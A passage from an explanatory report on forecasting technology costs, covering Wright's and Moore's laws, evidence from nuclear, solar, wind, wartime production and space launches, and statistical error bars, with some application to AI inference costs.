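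After m attempts, the average cost is roughly proportional to

m^(−1/(γd))

where γ (gamma) measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single component and equals 1 in the example. If the number of attempts grows in proportion to cumulative production, this is Wright's law with α = 1/(γd). With γ at 1, the learning rate is 50 per cent for independent components, 21 per cent when each change affects three, and 7 per cent when it affects ten. The total number of components makes no difference to the long-run rate.

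In real products, some components have more connections than others. The component that is hardest to improve eventually makes up most of the cost, as in the sum of parts above. In simulations with one such bottleneck, the cost stayed level for long periods and then dropped suddenly when a rare attempt succeeded. A cost that has been flat for a few years may therefore not have reached a floor, and could still fall after a breakthrough.

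The model cannot explain rising costs, because the engineer rejects every change that raises the cost. It also assumes a fixed design. Grubler describes an older hypothesis about why nuclear power became more expensive. As reactors spread, operators discover new problems, safety standards rise and the whole system becomes more complex, so the model's complexity parameter, d, would increase with experience. Buyers would then also be paying for a different product. McNerney, Farmer and Trancik make a similar point about the Model T Ford. Its cost followed Wright's law quite well from 1909 until production ended in the late 1920s, but Ford's next cars were better and cost more.

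Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, tested whether technologies improve more slowly when their parts interact more. They studied 27 fields whose performance had improved by 3 to 65 per cent a year. In each field's patents, they counted six words, including "prevent" and "undesirable", that often appear where an inventor describes one part interfering with another. Fields with fewer of these words tended to improve faster. The correlation between the improvement rate and the inverse of the word count was 0.56, so the count accounts for about 31 per cent of the variation. This is moderate support from a crude measure, since inventors also use such words for problems unrelated to interactions.

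Basnet and Magee also relay an engineering reason why computer chips improve so fast. Chips process information at very low power, so designers can isolate the components from one another. Machines that handle a lot of power need closely matched parts, and they produce side effects such as heat that designers must control.

### Unit size and repetition

A producer of small units gets more practice. One gigawatt of solar capacity takes about 3.3 million 300-watt panels, or nearly 22 doublings of cumulative output from the first panel. A single large reactor supplies the same capacity, and the whole French programme of 58 reactors amounted to fewer than six doublings.

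Pratama and colleagues cite several earlier findings that costs fall faster with experience for technologies with smaller units. They therefore measured experience by the number of units built rather than total capacity, and estimated the effect of unit size separately.

| Technology | Simple learning rate | Cost change per doubling of units built | Cost change per doubling of unit size |
|---|---|---|---|
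| Solar (large installations) | 27% | −22% | not estimated |
| Onshore wind | 9% | −5% | −14% |
| Coal | 8% | −14% | −14% |
| Offshore wind | −7% | +28% | −48% |
| Nuclear before 1967 | 21% | +12% | −43% |
| Nuclear after 1967 | −15% | +17% | 0% |

The nuclear rows suggest why costs stopped falling. Before 1967, nuclear power had a simple learning rate of 21 per cent, well within the usual range for solar panels. By this estimate, larger plants accounted for all of that fall in cost, while repetition was already raising costs. Once larger reactors stopped being cheaper per kilowatt, nothing offset that increase. The early figures may be unreliable because they draw on Lovering and colleagues' data, which include the experimental reactors that Koomey and colleagues object to. For the later period, Pratama and colleagues give a cost increase of 17 per cent per doubling in their table but 23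 per cent in their text.

Offshore wind shows that costs can rise with experience for reasons other than complexity. Developers used the shallow sites near the coast first, so later turbines had to stand in deeper water. In some years, larger turbines more than offset the added cost of deeper water. According to *How are future energy technology costs estimated?*, forecasters in the 2010s overestimated the cost reductions for nuclear power and underestimated those for offshore wind.

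Making units larger yields limited savings, even where it works well. Onshore wind turbines grew about a hundredfold, which accounts for 74 per cent of the change in their cost, but Pratama and colleagues expect them to grow by less than 50 per cent more by 2050. They project that an eightfold increase in installed capacity will reduce the cost per kilowatt by only 15 per cent, from $1,425 to $1,213, whereas the simple learning rate would imply a 24 per cent reduction. Companies can also increase size too quickly. When coal units grew faster than the industry's experience, the result was a cost penalty that the study estimates at 39 per cent.

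The case for small, repeated units is plausible, but it rests on comparing a few technologies that differ in many other ways. Pratama and colleagues' estimates of learning also include everything they could not separate from it, such as regulation and site quality. The learning estimates vary more from period to period than their estimates for size.

### Questions to ask of any technology

These histories suggest five questions, which apply to AI inference as much as to power stations.

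- Does it need an input whose price has no downward trend, and can producers still use less of that input? Inference needs electricity, and memory and rented chips can also become dearer. A flat electricity price sets a floor only once the energy used per token stops falling.
- Do the parts interact? A company can put a new model on existing chips without redesigning them, which favours fast improvement. Inside a data centre, the chips, power supply and cooling constrain one another much more.
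- Does each unit differ from the last? Data centres do, because each has its own site, grid connection and permits. If companies use the best sites first, later ones will cost more, as with offshore wind.
- Did past savings come from something that has a limit? Storing a model's parameters in 4 bits each instead of 16 cuts the memory they need by three quarters, but nobody can repeat that step many times.
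- Do requirements grow? They cannot raise the fixed-performance price, because the required score stays the same, but they can raise the cost of a task on the newest models.

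## Choosing between time and cumulative production as the predictor

If output keeps growing at its old rate, the generalised Moore's law and Wright's law give nearly the same price forecast. If a slump in demand stops that growth, Moore's law still predicts that the price will fall at its old rate, while Wright's law predicts a slower fall. Researchers have compared the two laws on past data and have also asked whether making more of a product causes it to become cheaper.

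### A contest between six rules

Nagy and colleagues used the 62 technologies in their database to test six rules from earlier research. Each rule relates the logarithm of cost linearly to one or two predictors, with production also in logarithms.

| Rule | Predictors of cost |
|---|---|
| Moore | The date |
| Wright | Cumulative production |
| Lagged Wright | Cumulative production up to the previous year |
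| Goddard | This year's production |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | This year's production, and cumulative production up to the previous year |
| Nordhaus | The date and cumulative production |

Under Goddard's rule, costs fall only because of economies of scale. Making more units this year lowers a factory's cost per unit, regardless of how many it made in earlier years.

For each technology, Nagy and colleagues fitted the rules to the data up to a given year, forecast the cost in every later year of the record, and repeated this for one past year after another. The rules that use production were given the actual production figures for the forecast years, which a real forecaster would have had to guess. The error was the logarithm of the actual cost minus the logarithm of the forecast, so a forecast of twice the true cost counted as equally bad as a forecast of half. The square root of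 the error's absolute value grew roughly linearly with the number of years ahead, so a starting error and a yearly increase could summarize each rule's performance over 37,745 errors.

Nordhaus's rule was dropped early because it fitted the past well but its forecasts had large, erratic errors, which is typical of a model with more parameters than the data can support. For the other five rules, the starting error was between 0.16 and 0.19 and the yearly increase between 0.024 and 0.028. A rule at the low end of both ranges would typically miss the cost ten years ahead by a factor of about 1.4, and one at the high end by about 1.7.

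Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law not far behind. Goddard's rule did significantly worse at short range. The rule of Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen did worse at long range, as did Moore's law, though by a smaller margin that was on the border of statistical significance. Errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between rules, so a forecaster gains more from knowing how erratic a technology's costs have been than from picking the best of the five rules. Beer, sodium, refined cane sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast.

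An earlier test favoured Wright's law more strongly. Alberth fitted experience curves to 12 technologies and forecast costs one to six doublings of output ahead, without predicting when each doubling would happen. The errors were centred on zero when measured in logarithms, but the forecasts were too low on average when measured in money. Lafond and colleagues report that Alberth found the experience curve vastly superior to a time trend, whereas their results are closer to the near-tie that Nagy and colleagues found. Alberth chose technologies that were still growing and warned that all of them had succeeded to some degree, so the near-tie in the two larger datasets is the better guide.

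### Sahal's identity

Sahal explained in 1979 why the two laws can look the same. Suppose cumulative production grows at a constant continuous rate g,

x = x0·e^(gt)

and cost follows Moore's law:

c = c0·e^(−μt)

The production equation gives the date as t = ln(x/x0)/g. Substituting this into the cost equation removes time from it:

c = c0·(x/x0)^(−μ/g)

This is Wright's law, with an exponent of

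α = μ/g

A cost that falls exponentially only because time passes will still follow Wright's law perfectly if production also grows exponentially. Likewise, if experience alone drives the cost down and production grows at a constant rate g, the cost falls exponentially over time at the rate μ = αg, where α is the exponent in Wright's law.

Nagy and colleagues found that cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. Lafond and colleagues' estimates for individual technologies show how well the identity α = μ/g holds. The measured α comes from a regression of cost changes on production changes, and μ/g comes from the average growth rates of cost and production.

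| Technology | Cost decline, μ | Growth of cumulative production, g | μ/g | Measured α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | 0.121 | 0.318 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Transistors | 0.498 | 0.582 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| DRAM | 0.446 | 0.634 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Beer | 0.036 | 0.146 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Laser diodes | 0.293 | 0.824 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Polystyrene | 0.061 | 0.214 | 0.29 | 0.16 |

The two columns differ most for laser diodes and polystyrene, whose production grew unevenly. For the other technologies, a learning rate adds almost no information beyond the two growth rates.

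### Why only irregular growth can separate the laws

Lafond and colleagues wrote both laws as statements about yearly changes, known as first differences. For Wright's law, the change in the logarithm of cost is

ln c(t) − ln c(t−1) = −α·[ln x(t) − ln x(t−1)] + noise

and for Moore's law it is

ln c(t) − ln c(t−1) = −μ + noise

The usual method fits a line to the levels of cost and assumes that cost stays near it. A model in first differences assumes that a shock changes the level of cost permanently, so each forecast starts from the latest observed cost. The choice matters when the latest cost is off the trend. Nagy and colleagues forecast solar electricity prices from a fitted line when recent prices had risen above it, so their forecast began with a sharp one-year drop. Lafond and colleagues preferred first differences partly because the usual regression showed signs of a spurious relationship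 in about half of their series, which can arise between any two series that both trend.

If cumulative production grows by the same percentage every year, the bracket in the Wright equation is a constant, and the two equations are identical. Only years of unusually fast or slow growth can show whether cost responds to production. Such years also make the estimate of α more precise, so if Wright's law is true, its forecasts improve when past production has grown irregularly.

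Cumulative production is seldom irregular, because it is a running total. A bad year for output is a small part of everything made so far. Lafond and colleagues derived an approximation for this smoothing:

σx ≈ σq·√tanh(g/2)

Here σq and σx measure how much the growth of annual and cumulative production vary, respectively, and tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which rises from 0 towards 1 as g increases. When output grows by about 10 per cent a year, σx is only about 22 per cent of σq. When output doubles every year, σx is about 58 per cent of σq, because recent output then makes up most of the total. Data from a fast-growing industry such as AI could therefore distinguish the two laws sooner than data on chemicals, if the industry's growth ever becomes uneven.

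Lafond and colleagues tested Wright's law and Moore's law on past data from 51 technologies. They estimated each law from only five yearly changes, forecast up to 20 years ahead, and repeated this from every possible starting year. They assumed that future cumulative production was known, which again favours Wright's law. Its forecasts were only slightly better, mostly at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts to compare. In the vast majority of cases, the two laws' forecast errors were in the same direction and of similar size. For solar panels, if production grows at its past rate, Wright's law implies a log rate of cost change of −0.1209 and Moore's law −0.1213.

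The five technologies whose cumulative production grew most unevenly are more informative than the average, though they do not settle whether time or cumulative production is the better predictor. For these five, the table gives the typical size, in log units, of the yearly cost changes that each law leaves unexplained.

| Technology | Unexplained by Wright's law | Unexplained by Moore's law |
|---|---|---|
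| Laser diodes | 0.227 | 0.202 |
| Wind turbines | 0.050 | 0.047 |
| Magnesium | 0.088 | 0.089 |
| Titanium sponge | 0.075 | 0.099 |
| Polystyrene | 0.097 | 0.086 |

Wright's law is clearly better for titanium sponge, Moore's law is better for laser diodes, wind turbines and polystyrene, and the two tie for magnesium. If production alone drove costs, Wright's law should have been better in most of these comparisons. But five short series are weak evidence, and errors in the production data would also make Wright's law look worse.

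Other evidence is mixed. Lafond and colleagues cite work by Magee and others on fields where experience, measured by annual patents, did not grow exponentially but costs still fell exponentially, as Moore's law predicts. Nagy and colleagues, however, note that information technologies have improved faster than exponentially over long periods, so Moore's law may do significantly worse than Wright's law in long-range forecasts.

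Space launches are a more recent case of uneven growth. According to *From Sputnik to Starship*, the annual payload sent to orbit grew by about 4 per cent a year between 2000 and 2019 and has grown by 31 per cent a year since 2020. Wright's law accounts for 79 per cent of the variation in launch cost since 1960, and Moore's law for 74 per cent. This small advantage is in fitting past costs, which Nordhaus's rule also did well in the contest.

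### How learning rates absorb outside progress

A law can forecast costs well without describing what causes them to fall. Rising production can lower costs, but falling costs also raise production, because a cheaper product usually sells more. Costs also fall for reasons unrelated to a product's own output, such as better materials from another industry. *The Perils of the Learning Model For Modeling Endogenous Technological Change* (Nordhaus, 2011) showed that an ordinary experience curve attributes the whole relationship between cost and production to experience.

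The argument takes four steps.

1. Let cost fall at a rate p that has two sources: experience, with a true exponent α, and outside progress at a rate h. Then p = h + αg, where g is the growth rate of production.
2. Let production grow because demand rises by itself at a rate z and because buyers respond to lower prices. If a 1 per cent price cut raises sales by ε per cent, then g = z + εp.
3. Solve the two equations together.
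4. Divide the rate of cost decline by the growth of production, as Sahal's identity says a fitted experience curve will do.

The exponent that a researcher would measure is then

measured exponent = (h + αz)/(z + εh)

The measured exponent equals the true α when h is zero. Otherwise it is too high, as long as α times ε is below 1. In Nordhaus's example, demand would grow by 4 per cent a year at constant prices, outside progress cuts costs by 1 per cent a year and ε is 1. If experience has no effect, the measured exponent is still 0.01/0.05 = 0.2, a learning rate of 13 per cent. If the true exponent is 0.25, the measured one is 0.4, so a true learning rate of 16 per cent appears as 24 per cent.

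The error occurs even if buyers do not respond to price (ε = 0). The measured exponent is then α + h/z, and outside progress still raises it because production and outside progress advance together.

The obvious remedy is to include both time and cumulative production in the regression, but their effects are nearly impossible to separate when production grows steadily. Nordhaus tried it on American business productivity from 1948 to 2007. With production alone, the learning exponent was 0.278. With a time trend added, it rose to 2.149, which would mean a 77 per cent improvement per doubling. Across 34 industries, only four had exponents between 0 and 0.5 without the time trend, and the estimates with and without it had a correlation of 0.009. These industries are much broader than single products such as solar panels, so the estimates are weak evidence about technology costs. Their instability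 is still a reason for caution, and it probably explains why Nordhaus's own rule forecast so badly in the contest.

The launch data show a similar effect on a smaller scale. The learning rate is about 21 per cent across the industry, but *From Sputnik to Starship* puts it at roughly 6 per cent within a family of rockets, after allowing for changes common to all rockets in a given year. Since 1995, the average cost has fallen more because customers switched to cheaper rockets than because each family improved.

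Nordhaus was mainly concerned about policy. A model that selects technologies by their future cost will favour those whose learning rates are overestimated, and it will overstate what a subsidy for early production can achieve.

### Wartime production as a natural experiment

To measure how production affects cost, researchers need output to change for reasons other than price, and abruptly enough not to resemble a time trend. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, found such a case in American military production during the Second World War. Defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942. In March 1942, the War Production Board cut its criteria for placing contracts to three, putting speed of delivery first and dropping price. Output of most weapons then levelled off and fell as battlefield needs changed.

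Ford began producing one of its armoured cars in May 1943. Monthly output peaked at 400 vehicles in September and had fallen sharply by the following spring, but the labour hours per vehicle kept falling more or less continuously. This decline in hours is hard to explain by economies of scale, which should have reversed when output fell, but it is consistent with either experience or the passage of time.

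To separate the effect of cumulative production from that of time, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer regressed changes in cost on changes in cumulative production, with a constant monthly trend for everything else. They used three datasets: labour hours for aircraft, ships and vehicles; early and late unit costs for individual products; and price indices for the contracts of different military branches. The learning rates below are converted from the exponents they estimated.

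| Data | Series used | Learning rate without a time trend | Learning rate with a time trend | Time trend's share of the cost decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours | 152 | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs | 523 | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 7 | 12% | 7% | 54% |

In all three datasets, adding the time trend to the regression lowers the learning rate, as Nordhaus's argument implies, but not to zero. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer conclude that experience and outside progress contributed about equally. The journal version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), describes the split as "roughly similar proportions".

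"About half" is a rough estimate. Time and cumulative production were still fairly closely related, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.86. In the contract data, the effect of experience is not statistically significant once the regression includes time, and it disappears if each branch has its own trend. The unit-cost data contain only two observations per product, so the estimate depends on assuming that hundreds of products shared the same learning rate. The labour data provide the strongest evidence that experience matters, but hours per aircraft could also have fallen because of more machinery.

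The split between time and cumulative production also depends on how much the factories had made before the war. *Online Appendix for "Can stimulating demand drive costs down?"* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2021) estimates this earlier experience at about 21 per cent of wartime output for aircraft, 1 per cent for tanks and 199 per cent for trucks. Other assumptions often gave time a larger role, but its share could not exceed about 70 per cent without implausible figures.

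Some evidence from single factories conflicts with the overall result. Mishina found that productivity at Boeing's B-17 plant stopped rising when production slowed, and rejected cumulative production as the cause of the savings. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer reply that his finding does not generalise to their data.

The war is a stronger test of causation than any peacetime price series, but wartime manufacturing differs from the AI industry. Factories mostly made fixed designs in huge numbers, whereas AI companies replace their models often. AI companies also pay for research that can make inference cheaper before they have served many tokens using it. Higher demand may encourage that research, in which case production would lower costs indirectly, but the wartime data cannot separate this effect from learning on the factory floor.

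### When the choice changes a forecast

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an industry's output has doubled every year and its price has fallen by 30 per cent a year, to $10. Cumulative production has also doubled every year, so the learning rate is 30 per cent too. Cumulative production is now about twice the latest year's output. If output stays flat, cumulative production grows by 50 per cent in the next year, 33 per cent in the second and 25 per cent in the third, reaching 2.5 times its current level. Over the same three years, it would reach 8 times its current level if output kept doubling annually, and 20.5 times if output tripled annually. The last column of the table assumes that experience and time each accounted for half of the past price decline, as in the wartime result.

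| Output over the next three years | Price under Moore's law | Price under Wright's law | Price if each explains half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triples every year | $3.43 | $2.11 | $2.69 |
| Doubles every year, as before | $3.43 | $3.43 | $3.43 |
| Stays flat | $3.43 | $6.24 | $4.63 |

While production keeps growing at its old rate, the date is the more practical predictor because it needs no production forecast. Such a forecast can go wrong, as it did in a backtest in *From Sputnik to Starship*, which fitted Wright's law to launches up to 2015 and extended past growth in payload in several ways. The results suggested that the method tends to underestimate price falls. The sector's growth was accelerating sharply, which projections from past trends could not anticipate.

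The choice matters when a forecaster has a specific reason to expect production growth to change, such as a shortage of electricity for data centres or a new use that multiplies demand. The two laws then give a range of forecasts. Weighting them equally gives a reasonable central estimate, though the evidence for equal weights comes largely from one study of weapons. Small fluctuations in demand barely change cumulative production, so they are not worth modelling this way.

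The choice of predictor matters most when somebody plans to change production on purpose. A government considering a subsidy, or a company considering a price cut to win volume, needs to know how much experience contributed to the past decline, which cannot be learned from a time trend. An ordinary learning rate will probably exaggerate the benefit. In the example above, if experience explains half of the past decline, one extra doubling of cumulative output lowers the price by about 16 per cent, rather than the 30 per cent implied by the fitted curve.

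## Putting error bars on a cost forecast

A single predicted price is hard to plan around. A company that signs a three-year contract because it expects the price to fall by 30 per cent a year also needs to know how likely the price is to fall by only 10 per cent, or to rise. Farmer and Lafond derived a formula for the errors to expect when extending a past trend with the generalised Moore's law, and tested it on thousands of past forecasts. Lafond and colleagues later adapted the approach to Wright's law.

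### Future shocks and errors in the trend

The method uses Moore's law in first differences, with a constant yearly trend plus random shocks. The shocks average zero, and each one changes the cost permanently. Statisticians call this model a random walk with drift. The standard deviation of the shocks, K, measures how volatile a technology's costs are.

The forecaster estimates μ by averaging the last m yearly changes in log cost, then extends that trend for τ years from the latest cost. Only the first and last costs in the window affect the estimate, since the average yearly change is the total change divided by m. If a price fell from $100 to $50 over five years, the estimated log rate is −0.14 per year, whatever path the price took. One unusual year at either end can therefore distort the trend.

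The likely size of the error follows from adding up variances (squared standard deviations):

1. Over the next τ years, τ new shocks hit the cost. Each has a variance of K², and the variances of independent shocks add up, so together they contribute K²τ.
2. The estimated trend is an average of m past changes, so its own variance is K²/m. The forecast repeats the error in the trend every year. After τ years the error is τ times as large, and its variance is τ² times as large, which contributes K²τ²/m.
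3. Past shocks are independent of future ones, so the two contributions also add up:

error variance = K²(τ + τ²/m)

The square root of this variance is the standard deviation of the error in log units. With a K of 0.10 and ten past changes, it is 0.10 one year ahead and 0.45 ten years ahead, so a typical error grows from about 10 per cent to a factor of about 1.6.

The two error terms, one from future shocks and one from not knowing the trend, are equal when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the data reach back. Beyond that, most of the error comes from the trend. In a ten-year forecast based on two yearly changes, five sixths of the error variance comes from not knowing the trend, and modeling future shocks more carefully will not reduce that part.

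### Correlated shocks and short series

Shocks in real cost data are not quite independent. A year with an unusually large fall tends to precede another one. Part of the reason is that many series record yearly averages, so a price cut in July lowers the average for that year and lowers the next year's average further. Farmer and Lafond allow for this by letting a fraction θ (theta) of each year's shock carry over into the following year's change. The variance becomes

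error variance = K²/(1 + θ²) × [(1 + 2θ(m−1)/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m) − 2θ]

Setting θ to zero gives the simple formula. When the data series and the forecast horizon are both long, a θ of 0.63, the value they chose, makes the variance nearly twice as large as in the simple formula and the error range about 1.4 times as wide in log units.

A short series requires a further correction because the forecaster has to estimate K from the same few changes. A volatile technology's costs can change steadily for five years by chance. Farmer and Lafond therefore use Student's t-distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal distribution when there are few data points. For a 95 per cent range, the forecaster multiplies the standard deviation by 2.78 with five past changes, by 2.26 with ten and by 2.04 with 33, instead of the usual 1.96. With only three changes, the expected squared error is infinite,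 so the method requires at least four changes, or five years of data.

### The test on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on the 53 technologies on their list whose costs had fallen significantly. They made 6,391 forecasts, each based on only five yearly cost changes and reaching up to 20 years ahead, as in Lafond and colleagues' later test of the two laws. They divided each error by the volatility estimated at the time of the forecast so they could pool steady technologies with erratic ones.

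The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts. With θ at 0.63, the predicted and actual errors agreed closely at horizons of three years or more. At one and two years, the actual errors were somewhat larger than predicted, though still within the range chance could produce. The simple formula with independent shocks underestimated the squared errors by about half.

The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because Farmer and Lafond chose a θ of 0.63 to make the average size of the errors match. When they estimated θ from the individual series, it averaged about 0.25, and the test rejected that value. The higher value may partly make up for other faults in the model, such as its failure to account for changing trends. But the errors also matched at 20 different horizons and followed the predicted t-distribution, and choosing a single parameter could not have guaranteed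 either result.

The pooled result also gives a lot of weight to long, low-volatility series, because the number of possible forecasts rises roughly with the square of a series' length. Based on the series lengths, the longest series, 79 years of American milk prices, accounts for 1,270 of the 6,391 forecasts, more than the four hardware technologies together (1,013). Farmer and Lafond found that weighting every technology equally does not change the results qualitatively.

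Forecast errors shrank as the window of past data grew from 4 to 16 changes, about as much as they should if trends are stable, so Farmer and Lafond recommend using all the available data. At long horizons, costs tended to be higher than forecast. This bias was not statistically significant up to 11 years ahead, and beyond that fewer technologies have long enough records.

Fast-improving technologies turned out to be the volatile ones. A straight line,

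K = 0.02 + 0.76μ

accounts for 87 per cent of the variation in K between technologies. Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect this. They suggest that investment in technology may involve a trade-off between risk and return, or that rapid improvement amplifies fluctuations. The practical consequence is large. A typical chemical has a K of about 0.07, and the four hardware technologies average about 0.3. With five past changes, a five-year forecast and independent shocks, the 95 per cent range extends a factor of 1.8 either side of the forecast for the chemical and a factor of 14 for the hardware.

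### Solar modules to 2030

Farmer and Lafond applied the method to solar modules, which cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. From 33 past price changes, they estimated a log rate of −0.10 and a K of 0.15. K was fairly high because prices were far from the trend in the early 2000s.

For 2030, 17 years ahead, the central forecast is $0.82 × e^(−1.7), or 15 cents. The simple formula gives a standard deviation of 0.15 × √(17 + 17²/33), or 0.76. The correction for correlated shocks raises it to 1.03. The price in 2030 would be as high as in 2013 if the forecast were 1.7 log units too low, or 1.65 standard deviations. The probability of an error at least that large in that direction is about 5 per cent. With independent shocks, it would be about 1 per cent. The same calculation for other years gives the following figures.

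| Year | Central forecast, per watt | 95% range | Chance of a price above the 2013 level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $0.74 | $0.55 to $1.00 | 26% |
| 2018 | $0.50 | $0.20 to $1.25 | 14% |
| 2023 | $0.30 | $0.07 to $1.26 | 8% |
| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.02 to $1.13 | 5% |

The forecast range widens every year, but a price rise becomes less likely because the trend lowers the whole range faster than the errors widen it. A forecaster can therefore be quite sure that something will get cheaper and still have little idea what it will cost in 17 years.

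The central forecast is a median, so the price is equally likely to be higher or lower. The average is higher than the median because the range, measured in cents, extends much further above the median than below it. For 2030 the average is about 26 cents, which is the better figure for budgeting an expected bill.

The method can also estimate when one technology will become cheaper than another. Farmer and Lafond imagined a competitor that cost a third as much as solar modules in 2013 and whose price had no trend. If the log of solar's price falls by 0.10 a year, solar has an even chance of being cheaper after ln(3)/0.10, or 11, years. A more volatile competitor price would leave that date unchanged but make it less certain which technology will be cheaper before or after it.

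### How experts and energy models did

The usual alternative to extending a trend is expert elicitation, in which specialists each give a middle estimate and a range for a future cost. They may know about a new factory or a laboratory result that the price history cannot reflect. Their forecasts can be too low or too high. Farmer and Lafond cite evidence that forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. Battery forecasts have been much too high. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* reports that 1,100 expert forecasts for electric trucks, taken together, put battery packs at around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. Actual pack prices fell to that level in 2024.

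*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, by Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), reports the first systematic comparison of the two approaches. They took six energy technologies that had both expert forecasts and cost records, and made forecasts from various past years with four statistical methods based on Wright's law or Moore's law. They then compared both the expert and the model-based forecasts with actual costs in 2019.

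The experts' ranges were too narrow. The statistical methods' 5th-to-95th-percentile ranges contained the actual cost much more often. Wide ranges alone could achieve that, but the statistical medians were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, the Italian climate research centre's summary of the study. The experts' ranges for 2030 were again generally narrower than those of the statistical methods.

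For five of the six technologies, the median forecasts from both approaches were higher than the actual cost in 2019. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause is a change across the energy sector, driven by policy and by social and market forces. If so, the six technologies provide much less evidence than six independent cases would, because one common change could have made most of the forecasts too high. The comparison covers ten years at most, and Meng and colleagues warn against concluding from it that models generally beat experts.

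It is safer to widen the range on both sides than to adjust every forecast downwards, because the direction of the errors seems to depend on the period and the industry. In Farmer and Lafond's larger sample, for example, long-range forecasts tended to be too low.

Large energy models did worse than either, at least for solar power. These models simulate the energy system and the economy together to find cheap ways of meeting a climate target, and they inform the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,905 model projections of how fast the cost of solar installations would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections averaged 2.6 per cent a year, and all were below 6 per cent. The actual fall was 15 per cent a year. By 2020, solar installations cost about 20 per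 cent of their 2010 level, compared with 77 per cent in the average projection.

Many of these models already use Wright's law, but their builders add cost floors and limits on how fast the technology can spread, partly to prevent implausibly fast growth in the results. Way and colleagues show that solar costs repeatedly fell below these floors, and they know of no empirical evidence for such floors. The modellers call their results projections and do not intend them as forecasts. Still, a forecast of 2020 solar costs published in 2010 using plain Wright's law was far more accurate than any of these projections.

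Solar costs also fell faster than their long-run trend, at 15 per cent a year, but the fall was within the range that reasonable error bars would have covered. A forecast that assumed a log rate of −0.10 would have been too high by 0.63 log units after ten years. That miss looks huge next to the energy models' projections, but it is less than one standard deviation, which is 0.73 at ten years with the volatility and length of record in the solar example above. The comparison is rough because it sets the cost of whole installations against parameters estimated from module prices.

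Way and colleagues used the Wright's law version of the method for their own forecasts and backtested it on solar, wind, batteries and electrolysers (machines that make hydrogen from water). Most later costs for the first three fell within the 95 per cent ranges. The electrolyser forecasts were less accurate because the cost record was short and volatile, but their ranges were wide enough to reflect this. In the scenario with the fastest growth of clean energy, the 95 per cent range for solar electricity in 2050 runs from about $2 to $40 per megawatt-hour. The top of that range is about 20 times the bottom, but a buyer may care only about the difference, which is about $38 per megawatt-hour.

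These ranges and the backtests both treat future production as known. In practice, it has to be forecast too, which adds error. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026) forecasts with 90 per cent probability that the world's solar panels will generate between 13 and 470 petawatt-hours a year by 2050. If cumulative production were uncertain by the same factor of 36, Wright's law with solar's exponent of 0.38 would give a nearly fourfold range of costs, even before adding shocks or error in the exponent.

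### When the error bars are too narrow

The formula accounts for error in measuring the trend but assumes that the true trend never changes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster has ten past changes, a log rate of −0.30 and a K of 0.10. With independent shocks, the standard deviation of the forecast error five years ahead is 0.27. If the true log rate slows to −0.10 right after the forecast, the cost in five years will be one log unit above the forecast, or 2.7 times as high, which is almost impossible under the formula.

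Farmer and Lafond's data contain several lasting changes in trend, and their pooled errors include the effects, so on average the ranges allow for some breaks. But they chose the 53 technologies by looking at each one's whole record, which nobody forecasting from the middle of it could have done. A technology that became cheaper for ten years and more expensive for the next ten would probably have failed their filter, as nuclear electricity did. The true chance of a rise is therefore probably higher than the formula gives. They also repeated the test with half of the 53 removed at random and found similar errors, but that test still left out the 13 technologies they had excluded.

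After a cost trend breaks, the forecaster has to choose between the full record, whose trend is outdated, and the data since the break, which may be too few to estimate the new trend precisely. *From Sputnik to Starship* found signs that launch costs have fallen faster with experience since about 2010. Its central projection, in which the cost per kilogram falls from about $3,800 to $300 by 2040, assumes that payload keeps growing at its average rate since that year. That is reasonable if the change lasts, but the formula cannot be used to predict whether it will.

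A cost trend can also break slowly, as the cost approaches a floor. Way and colleagues leave floors out, and solar's history supports that choice. In *Dynamic models for clean energy technology diffusion and improvement*, Baumgärtner (2025) split the cost of solar and wind electricity into components and forecast each one. Baumgärtner concluded that solar will probably keep getting cheaper but wind may soon reach its floor. An arbitrary floor can ruin a forecast, as it did in the energy models, but a floor based on a specific cost component deserves some weight.

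When the cost history is short, the t-distribution accounts for uncertainty in K but not in the choice of model. *The structure of technological learning* studied electrolysers and found that several defensible models gave materially different projections even with the same learning rate. The models differed, for instance, in whether experience with one type of electrolyser or in one region lowers costs for other types or regions. A forecaster also can't estimate θ from a few data points, so has to borrow it from other technologies. The relation between how fast costs fall and how volatile they are provides a similar check on K. If costs fall fast but K is far below what that relation predicts, luck is a likely explanation, and the larger, predicted value is safer to use.

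Experts may be more useful here if they assess a technology's characteristics rather than forecast its price. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology's components are and how much each installation needs customising. Researchers then assign the technology the learning rates that similar technologies have had. In a check against the past costs of solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with 83 to 100 per cent of actual costs.

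Choosing a series because it fell fast makes its estimated trend likely to be too steep. A wider range does not correct this, because the formula assumes that the estimate is as likely to be too steep as too shallow. If 20 technologies all had a true log rate of −0.10 and a K of 0.15, and each had two years of data, chance alone would make the fastest appear to fall at about −0.30 a year. Extended for five years, that trend gives a price of 22 per cent of today's level, while the true trend gives 61 per cent.

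The standard remedy is to move the measured trend towards the average of the comparison class:

adjusted trend = w × measured trend + (1 − w) × class average

w = S²/(S² + K²/m)

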